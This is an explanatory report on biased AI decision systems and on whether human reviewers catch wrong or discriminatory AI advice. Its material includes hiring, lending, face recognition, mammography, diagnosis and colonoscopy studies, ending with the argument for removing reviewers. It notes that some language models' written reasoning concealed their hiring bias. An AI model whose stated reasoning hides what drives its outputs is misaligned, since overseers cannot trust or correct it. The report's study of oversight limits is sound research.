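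The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the administration had used nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way, and later fined it €2.75 million. It is harder to establish how much biased past decisions also shaped the scores. If they did, deleting the nationality field would not have removed their influence.

The model was also only one cause of the harm. Officials investigated whole childcare agencies and treated their customers as suspects, and they applied the law so strictly that a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could force a family to repay a full year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Biased selection made some families more likely to face this treatment, but even random selection would have ruined some families. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and more than 40,000 parents have since been recognised as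 victims.

### Inputs that reveal a group

A harmless-looking input can reveal information that a developer has removed. *Designing for Ethical AI* (Narayanan, 2025), a thesis on hiring software, gives the example of a postcode that affects whether a candidate counts as qualified. Where ethnic groups live in different districts, the postcode partly indicates ethnicity.

The bias checklist cites a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury all predicted a stroke, although the checklist does not regard them as truly relevant to stroke prediction. They identify people who see doctors often, whose strokes are therefore more likely to be on record. A person at equal risk who rarely sees a doctor would get a lower score.

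Adding inputs can make this worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows that when the label is a poor substitute for the outcome that matters, an input can improve the prediction of the label while worsening the prediction of that outcome. Distance from a clinic could have this effect in the hospital example. Patients who live far away may go less often, which lowers their costs but also makes them sicker. A model given the distance would predict their costs better and move them further down the list.

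AI-writing detectors can mistake writing by non-native English speakers for AI text. Many detectors measure how easily a language model could have guessed each word from the words before it. AI text tends to be predictable, but so does text by someone with a limited English vocabulary. In a 2023 study reprinted in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these essays as AI-written, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders.

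Liang and colleagues then used ChatGPT to change the essays' vocabulary. The detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after it enriched their wording, and more of the American pupils' essays after it simplified theirs. This is good evidence that vocabulary caused much of the gap. It also means that a student who used AI to polish an essay could be less likely to be accused than one who wrote it alone.

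Newer tests show that the rate of false accusations varies widely between detectors of AI-written text. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic texts that non-native speakers wrote before ChatGPT existed. Four detectors wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the texts, three flagged between 16% and 26%, and six flagged at least 88%. A high rate of false accusations is therefore avoidable, but the test did not measure how much AI-written text the four detectors with the lowest rates would catch.

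Park and colleagues had no comparable texts by native speakers, so they could not measure the gap between native and non-native writers. Instead, they compared each text with a version that a native-speaking editor had corrected. The comparison showed that some detectors still respond to style, but in opposite directions. Editing cut one detector's false-positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6% and raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%.

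The 2023 study did not include commercial products such as Turnitin, which many universities use. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that Turnitin later reported a significant gap in its own detector only on texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words. A school could check how a detector treats its students by running it on essays they wrote under supervision.

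### Stereotypes in language models

Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, which associates names, jobs and personal qualities with particular groups. When an employer uses such a model to rate CVs, an applicant's name may affect the rating, even though the employer did not choose a biased label or train the model on its own past hiring.

Auditors test for bias by giving a model the same CV under different names. In a 2025 study in *PNAS Nexus*, An, Huang and colleagues had five widely used models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models generally scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, and Black men lower than comparable White men. At a given cut-off score, these differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points. That is too small to notice in a single CV, but a two-point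 difference across 10,000 applicants from a group would change the number hired by 200.

Karvonen and Marks got a different result in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) when they added details that a real employer might include, such as a company description and an instruction to accept only the best candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, and the models favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Telling the models not to discriminate did not reliably remove the gap. The models could also react to clues such as a candidate's college, and their written reasoning did not reveal the bias.

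Stereotypes in the training data alone do not explain these findings. Developers also train models to avoid discrimination, which may push some results the other way. Newer models have since replaced the ones used in both studies. An employer therefore can't infer from either study which applicants its own system favours, and would have to test the model with the instructions it uses.

### Why a reviewer usually cannot see the gap

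An auditor can test a hiring model for bias by changing the name on a CV and running the model again. A recruiter sees only one score for each CV and cannot tell what it would have been under another name. Doctors have the same difficulty. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that clinicians may not know that a Black patient's low risk score can reflect past undertreatment rather than good health.

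Reviewers also tend to see only the cases that a system selects. A nurse who checks whether patients A, B and C need extra help will find that all three do. However carefully she reviews the list, she will not discover that patient D is missing from it, because she never opens D's file.

At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors saw information from patients' records as well as the score, and could decide whom to enrol. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have produced 26.9%. The doctors therefore corrected little of the bias, if any, although factors such as eligibility rules also affected enrolment. Experiments on how people respond to biased advice can better separate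 people's judgement from such factors.

A reviewer can find the gap in aggregate results, but only with enough cases. At a threshold of 0.85, the National Physical Laboratory recorded false matches in 1.2% of searches for Black women and none for White women. Even with 3,914 searches across all groups, this difference could have been due to chance. A small employer or a single school may never have enough cases to detect a harmful gap.

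Someone checking a deployed system for bias also needs to know which group each case belongs to. Many organisations do not record this, and some may not be allowed to. US lenders must collect data on race for most mortgages, but generally may not ask about it for other consumer loans. EU data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity and health, though the AI Act permits some use of such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. An organisation can estimate ethnicity from names and addresses instead, but errors in the estimates can hide a real gap between groups or suggest a false one.

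Software often gives little help with bias even when the data exist. Narayanan used data on hiring and employment to test eight tools that let companies build prediction models without specialist staff. Very few had a display that compared results between groups, and most left users to find and correct bias themselves.

Results may also fail to reach the people who could act on them. The Home Office commissioned the face-recognition tests in winter 2023. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. It called this "disappointing" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

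## Do human reviewers catch wrong or discriminatory AI advice?

Reviewers catch some wrong AI advice but miss much of it, and they also reject a good deal of correct advice. Data from daily work seldom show why, but in an experiment, researchers know which outputs are wrong and can change the advice while keeping the cases the same.

### Radiologists and false ratings

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The screen also showed a rating that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen these ratings. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

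| Radiologists | Correct when the suggested rating was right | Correct when the suggested rating was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 people) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher. Even they gave a wrong rating more often than the right one when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The true catch rate is at least as high as the rate in the right-hand column, because a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and then choose another wrong rating.

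The radiologists did not simply copy the AI's suggestions. When the suggestion was right (middle column), they still gave a different rating about one time in five, and these were false overrides. Some of the gap between the columns may come from right suggestions helping the radiologists, as well as from wrong ones misleading them.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a smaller experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Lack of skill cannot explain these errors of omission, because the same readers found most of the cancers unaided.

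### Doctors and wrong diagnoses

An AI system can also be consistently wrong about one group of patients. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states would catch such errors. The clinicians read descriptions and viewed chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, then judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

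Each clinician judged two cases alone and six with an AI model's predictions. For three of the six, the predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one such model, which gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw a heat map showing which parts of the X-ray had most influenced the model.

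Working alone, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 points with heat maps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 points with heat maps. The heat maps may have helped somewhat with the biased model, but the difference of about two points could easily be chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2).

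The maps did contain a clue that the biased model was unreliable, because for patients over 80 they highlighted signs of low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. But a clinician had to realise that the highlighted area was irrelevant and conclude that the prediction was unreliable. The clinicians in this trial could see part of the basis for the biased advice, and it still misled them. This is a problem for the US rule that exempts some software from device regulation if a professional can review the basis of its advice.

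Explanations made little difference to drug doses either. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed two drugs for each of 16 patients. AI suggestions significantly shifted the doses, but adding a simple list of the factors behind a suggestion did not shift them further. Doctors' opinions of how useful the explanations were did not predict whether the explanations had influenced them, so a hospital cannot find out how much a tool influences its staff just by asking them.

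Training doctors to evaluate AI output critically did not prevent automation bias in a trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included this training. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult diagnoses from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual sources. Half the doctors received the chatbot's answers unaltered, while the other half received answers with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

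Assessors who did not know which answers each doctor had received scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning. Doctors given unaltered AI answers averaged 84.9% and those given answers with errors averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. If these averages cover all six cases and the two groups did equally well on the three without errors, the differences on the three falsified cases were about twice as large.

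The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it cannot show whether the course helped. It shows that telling overseers about automation bias, as a provider might do to satisfy Article 14, is not enough to protect them from it. Nobody required these doctors to consult the chatbot, so pressure to use it cannot explain the result.

### The European Commission's hiring and lending experiment

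A diagnosis is right or wrong, but a hiring decision can be accurate and still discriminate. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied both problems in a single experiment with professional recruiters and bankers. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe its three steps:

1. **Applicants:** In February 2023, 528 adults in Italy and Germany did two tasks. In one, which stood for a job, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. In the other, they received a loan of 100 units that grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back.
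2. **AI systems:** The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent.
3. **Reviewers:** In summer 2023, 1,411 recruiters and bankers from the two countries each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Roughly a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

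The researchers told people using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told those using the fair AI that relying on it would prevent such discrimination. The screen also showed users of the generic AI the grade it gave each applicant for gender and nationality.

The warning had no visible effect. Participants followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, and the two groups gave their systems similar ratings for fairness and accuracy. Without AI, participants tended to choose women over otherwise similar men. With the fair AI, they showed no such preference, and with the discriminatory AI, they tended to choose men. The discriminatory AI also made participants less likely to choose Italians.

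The evidence is stronger on nationality than on gender. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), describes the influence of the AI's gender grades as marginal and finds the shift against women particularly among male participants.

Participants nevertheless largely ignored the AI's ratings. When it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The next table compares the results of their choices with those of always following the AI.

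| Average result per chosen applicant | No AI | Fair AI | Discriminatory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankers' choices: units repaid | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| If bankers had followed the AI | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Recruiters' choices: sums solved | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| If recruiters had followed the AI | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Without AI, the professionals picked applicants no better than chance, and access to AI did not improve their choices. The researchers had trained the models on these same applicants, so the advice was probably better than it would be for new ones. Still, most participants would have earned more in the experiment by accepting the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the participants showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

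People can often reject an AI system's advice and still absorb its bias, so a low rate of agreement with the system does not guarantee against discrimination. Suppose recruiters working alone choose the woman in 53 of 100 pairs of a man and a woman. They then use an AI that recommends the man every time, and choose the woman in 48 pairs. They have rejected its advice 48 times, but they now choose women less often than men.

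Participants' own preferences also influenced their choices, to about the same degree with the fair AI, the discriminatory AI and no AI. Before making any choices, 60% said they preferred German applicants, and people in both countries tended to favour their own nationality. The fair AI did not remove these preferences, but it also did not help people discriminate more precisely, which had been one of the researchers' concerns.

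In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they saw their role as representing their employer and were reluctant to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer instructions on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

The Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim. Whether it supports the second depends on what human oversight is compared with. People advised by the discriminatory AI treated women and Italians worse than people without AI did. But an employer that let the same AI decide alone would probably have discriminated more, since the reviewers rejected so much of its advice.

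The set-up was also artificial. Recruiters rarely choose between two people from a list of six characteristics, including nationality, and some participants objected to the characteristics chosen.

### Hiring advice that favours one race

American participants were far more compliant in an experiment with CVs. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited 528 people online and gave each four hiring tasks. In each task, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all with similar qualifications. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and anyone who avoided him had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other.

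The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations. Participants did the first task without recommendations, then saw neutral, moderately biased and severely biased ones in random order. The moderate bias either matched the bias the researchers had measured in real language models or reversed it. The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

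| AI advice | AI recommendations that favoured White candidates | Participants' choices that favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly and departed from the severe bias only about one time in ten. The results for low-status jobs were similar. Even people who called the recommendations poor were 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when the advice was severely biased against White candidates than when they had no advice.

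Wilson and colleagues had matched the four qualified CVs, so the AI's advice could decide between nearly equal candidates, and participants lost nothing by following it. The results therefore don't show that participants would have followed advice to choose a bad candidate. The researchers also excluded every task in which someone chose the unqualified candidate, which removed some of the least careful work. Most participants were not professional recruiters, although people with hiring experience seemed no more resistant to the bias.

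The bias was also hard to see. In the University of Washington's release *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025), lead author Kyra Wilson says people accepted the bias unless it was obvious. Each participant saw only one severely biased list, and a single list that recommends two White men could have an explanation other than bias. A recruiter who reviews hundreds of lists is more likely to notice a pattern, but only if they keep track of the recommendations. The same release cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they do not reject applicants without human review.

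### Recruiters at work in Denmark

Evidence from real recruitment is more encouraging. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied 58,765 vacancies that recruiters handled at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. Kaya works at Jobindex. For each vacancy, an AI system lists 100 candidates. The recruiter can review or skip the list, then searches a database of more than 180,000 CVs and decides whom to contact.

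Kaya and Bogers calculated the ratio of women's chance of selection to men's, where 1 means equal chances. If Jobindex had simply contacted the AI's top candidates, the ratio would have been 0.70. It was 0.81 for recruiters who searched without the AI's list and 0.85 for those who used both the list and their own searches.

Recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed, so the gap between 0.81 and 0.85 could reflect different kinds of jobs. Comparing candidates only within the vacancies where recruiters used the list avoids this problem. In those vacancies, the AI's top candidates had a ratio of 0.71, those whom recruiters picked from the list had 0.79, and those they found afterwards had 0.88. Recruiters corrected part of the imbalance by selecting from the AI's list and more of it by looking beyond the list. Reviewers in the Commission's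 and Wilson's experiments could not bring in other candidates.

The Danish recruiters may not have noticed any bias. Jobindex hides names, photos and gender, so they are unlikely to have set out to contact more women. They may have judged experience differently from the AI, which had learned partly from feedback from candidates whom recruiters had previously contacted. The ratio also compares all the women in the database with all the men, whether or not they suited the job. It measures a change in gender balance and cannot show how many individual recommendations were wrong.

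### When people follow advice and when they resist it

Both automation bias and algorithm aversion appear in these studies, sometimes in the same people. No experiment varied all the likely causes, so any explanation must rely on comparing studies that also differ in other ways. Four conditions seem to matter most.

**How often the AI is wrong.** People have little reason to keep checking a system that is nearly always right. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did better with a lower-quality AI than with a higher-quality one, a result he described as "falling asleep at the wheel". The EU staff who checked airline passenger matches had good reason to check carefully, because most of the matches were wrong. But frequent errors can also make people dismiss a system altogether, as happens with false alarms.

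Participants in the Commission's experiment received no feedback on the results of their choices, so seeing the AI make errors cannot explain their aversion to it. They also could not learn that the AI predicted performance better than they did.

Reviewers' own knowledge seems to help them resist bad AI advice, but only if they use it. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong ratings best, presumably because they had a firmer view of each image. Wilson's participants had almost no basis for overruling the AI, since the qualified candidates were about equally good. Without the AI's help, the British screening readers could find most of the cancers it missed, but they still overlooked many of them when they used the AI and it gave no prompt.

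People can also overestimate what they know. The recruiters and bankers told Gaudeul and colleagues that they could judge individual cases better than an AI could, but their choices were no better than chance. Such confidence leads to algorithm aversion whether or not it is justified.

In a 2023 experiment cited by Gaudeul and colleagues, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations did not increase their trust. An officer who accepts only advice he agrees with will reject some of the system's errors, but he will also keep his own mistakes and feel surer of them.

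People sometimes follow AI advice that conflicts with their prior views. Wilson's participants followed advice that went against racial stereotypes about as readily as advice that matched them, and a test of their unconscious associations did not predict who would follow it. Prior views may matter less when the reviewer has no strong reason to prefer one candidate.

The Commission's interviews suggest that reviewers go along with a biased system more easily when its preferences match the organisation's. The experiment did not test this directly, because it paid everyone for performance and nobody had a manager. In a workplace, a reviewer may have to justify every override but never an acceptance, which makes agreeing safer even for someone who doubts the output. A reviewer who is held responsible for every missed danger may act even on warnings that are probably false.

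If this account is right, automation bias should be more common than algorithm aversion when reviewers have learned to trust a system, lack time or independent information, and lose nothing by accepting its output. Algorithm aversion should be more common when reviewers are confident in their own judgement and never see evidence that the advice is better. The same recruiter might show both, by accepting an AI's ranking of 200 unfamiliar applicants and then rejecting its advice on the three people she has interviewed.

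People also defer to colleagues who are wrong, so replacing the AI with a human adviser would not necessarily solve the problem. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and it harmed their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. The intensive-care experiment points somewhat the other way, because AI suggestions significantly shifted the doses while information about what other doctors had prescribed did not.

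### How far planted errors carry over to daily work

Researchers plant many errors because they need enough of them to measure. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, and in the trial in Pakistan, half of the cases had falsified advice. Sánchez notes that the mammography figure is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. A high error rate exaggerates the total damage, but it also gives participants more chances to notice that something is wrong, so reviewers might catch an even smaller share of errors if only one suggestion in a hundred were wrong.

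The balance between missed errors and false overrides changes as well. Suppose an AI system is wrong about 20 of 1,000 mammograms, and very experienced radiologists behave as they did in the experiment. They would give a wrong rating to about 11 of the 20 images with wrong suggestions and about 173 of the 980 with right suggestions. A hospital that looked only at the 46% accuracy on wrong suggestions would overlook most of the mistakes, although a missed cancer can do far more harm than an unnecessary follow-up.

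In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, the biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points and the standard model raised it by 2.9. If those effects stayed the same, access to AI would raise average accuracy as long as fewer than about one in five cases involved the biased kind of prediction. But if the bias affected only patients over 80, they could receive worse diagnoses while the hospital's overall accuracy improved.

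Laboratory studies could underestimate or overestimate how well reviewers catch bad AI advice at work. A doctor at the bedside can examine the patient again, order a test or ask a colleague, and knows that a mistake could hurt someone. Participants reading written cases have none of those options and no patient at risk, but they also aren't interrupted by phone calls or rushed by other patients waiting. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones, depending on how the researchers wrote them.

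Evidence from clinics suggests that people also fail to catch wrong AI advice outside the laboratory. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a study of a language model that advised clinicians in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Reviewers later found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient visits (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations also appeared in the clinicians' final notes. Clinicians therefore stopped at most 42% of the harmful advice before it reached the record. Some clinicians may have planned the same treatment before they saw the advice, in which case the AI failed to correct their mistake rather than causing it.

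The same study found 118 visits in which using the model fully removed an existing risk. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure within 14 days, and its investigators attributed no serious harm to the AI. Harmful advice can enter a patient's notes without changing the patient's outcome, because many illnesses pass by themselves and a pharmacist or a follow-up visit may catch the mistake. Two weeks is also too short to reveal some harms, such as a missed cancer.

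## Are decisions better with a person and an AI together than with either alone?

A person working with an AI system usually does better than the person alone, but on average the pair does worse than the better of the two alone. For example, a doctor might diagnose 75% of cases correctly alone and 82% with the help of an AI system that gets 90% right by itself. A hospital that tested only the doctor, with and without the AI, would see a gain of seven points but would not learn that the AI alone does eight points better than the pair.

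Comparing people who use an AI with people working alone helps an organisation decide whether to give its staff an AI tool. This comparison cannot show whether a system that already works well needs a human reviewer, because that depends on how well the AI performs alone, which many studies don't measure.

### Averages from hundreds of experiments

The largest summary of the evidence is Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), *AutoAnalysis*, a meta-analysis of 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. To combine tasks with different scoring systems, it uses Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary), with a small correction for experiments with few participants. If exam scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

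Pairs of a person and an AI did better than people alone, with an effect size (g) of 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pair would beat about 70% of people working alone. Pairs did worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone, with a g of –0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments, because most of the 451 experiments did not test the AI alone.

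A negative g may mean that the person is spoiling the output of an AI that does better alone, or that the AI is misleading a person who does better alone, so it does not show which partner to remove. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI, the same researchers found that pairing improved results where people were better than the AI and worsened them where the AI was better. Overall, g was 0.64 compared with people alone and –0.23 compared with the better of the two alone. The 2026 analysis draws on almost entirely different studies, so the shortfall is not limited to older AI.

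The averages are a poor guide to any one workplace. Results varied widely between experiments, which measured outcomes as different as speed, accuracy and creative quality. Gains over people alone were larger in smaller experiments, so 0.53 may be too high. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduces the shortfall from –0.35 to –0.20. That comparison is also slightly biased against the pair, because the higher of two measured averages is often higher partly by luck.

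AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage. They also found that pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. They treat this as an idea for future experiments, because the studies with divided tasks may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### Dividing the work in breast screening

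A Swedish trial of breast screening tested dividing the work between radiologists and an AI system. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report results for about 106,000 women. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. For the other half, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also helped radiologists find suspicious areas.

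Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, with the same low rate of false alarms. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the true effect could be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance that up to 20% more would count as no worse than standard screening, so the top of that range was only just within their limit.

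The trial shows that a screening programme can drop the second human reading of most scans without finding fewer cancers. It had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it cannot show whether the remaining radiologist improved the results. It also did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers it found would never have caused harm.

### First and second opinions in diagnosis

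Two smaller trials of diagnosis did test the AI alone. In the first, by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Access to the model made no significant difference to their scores, although the model alone scored far higher.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same cases and scoring but changed how doctors and the model worked together. The researchers instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case, list where its answer agreed and disagreed with the doctor's, and criticise each diagnosis. Of 70 doctors, 27 saw the AI's opinion before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, then saw the AI's opinion and could revise their answers.

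| Trial and measure | People without AI | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish screening: cancers caught | 73.8% | 80.5% | Not tested |
| Goh: median diagnostic score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett: average diagnostic score | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% |

The new design seems to have closed most of the gap between the doctor-AI pairs and the AI alone, though the doctors in the later trial also had more experience with generative AI. The remaining differences were not statistically significant, but the trial included only 30 answers from the AI alone, so it could have missed a real difference. It gives no sign that the doctors added accuracy, and no good evidence that they reduced it.

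The order of opinions also mattered. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor answered first, compared with 3% when the AI did. The model had instructions to ignore the doctor's answers, but its answers still seem to have shifted towards them, as happened with models in the experiments by Lopez and colleagues. Among the doctors who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 8%.

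### Do clinicians lose skill when they rely on AI?

An hour-long trial cannot show how months of relying on AI affect reviewers. The best-known evidence on this question comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The doctors then used it on some days and not on others. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, but in only 22.4% of patients examined without it in the three months after. If the patients were comparable, the doctors missed adenomas in about one in five patients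 in whom they would previously have found one.

The patients may not have been comparable, although the fall in adenoma detection remained after adjustment for age and sex. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and they carried out almost twice as many examinations as before. Doctors using AI also found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Loss of skill may explain part of the fall, but so may the change in patients or the heavier workload.

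Later studies found no general decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after giving it up, a difference small enough to be chance. Inexperienced doctors did so more often while they had the AI, but showed no significant gain or loss afterwards. Some of them performed fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase, too few to reveal a modest change.

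A three-year Japanese study of 53 doctors, summarised in *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), found that those who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving on examinations done without AI. But a letter about that study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers without AI as with it. The letter suggests that the AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. The study did not assign patients at random, so this finding isn't settled and needs further research. A doctor's overall detection rate could also hold steady while the ability to find the most serious growths declines.

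The evidence so far supports concern about loss of skill but does not establish how common it is. Even a modest loss would matter for oversight, because reviewers would catch fewer errors while their role still formally existed. It would also make the AI look better by comparison, which would strengthen the case for removing the reviewers even if the AI had not improved.

### The argument for removing the reviewer

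In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that some medical tasks will soon be safer without a doctor's review. They say that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. Where AI is consistently better alone, they expect doctors' attempts to correct it to make the results worse. They blame loss of skill and algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms that is strongest among experts.

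A reviewer can catch many of an AI system's errors and still make its decisions less accurate overall. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the system's errors but also changes some of its right answers to wrong ones. As the system improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to override by mistake, so the mistaken overrides can come to outnumber the corrections.

| Share of AI outputs that are wrong | Errors the reviewer corrects per 1,000 outputs | False-override rate at which the reviewer adds as many errors |
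|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 12.5% |
| 5% | 25 | 2.6% |
| 1% | 5 | 0.5% |

If an AI is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer who rejects more than one correct output in 200 increases total errors. Few people are likely to reject so few. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the very experienced radiologists changed about 18% of the AI's correct ratings. At the rates measured there, they would have reduced the number of wrong ratings only if the AI were wrong more than about 28% of the time. Many of those changes may not have affected a patient's care, since a radiologist can disagree about the exact rating and still make the same decision about further tests.

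epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) takes much of its evidence from simulated patients and written cases. In one test it describes, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while doctors did so in 15.9% of a subset. In another, a Google system chose appropriate treatment in 90% of 159 simulated consultations, compared with 37% for primary care doctors. Newer models have since replaced these, so the results probably understate what AI can now do.

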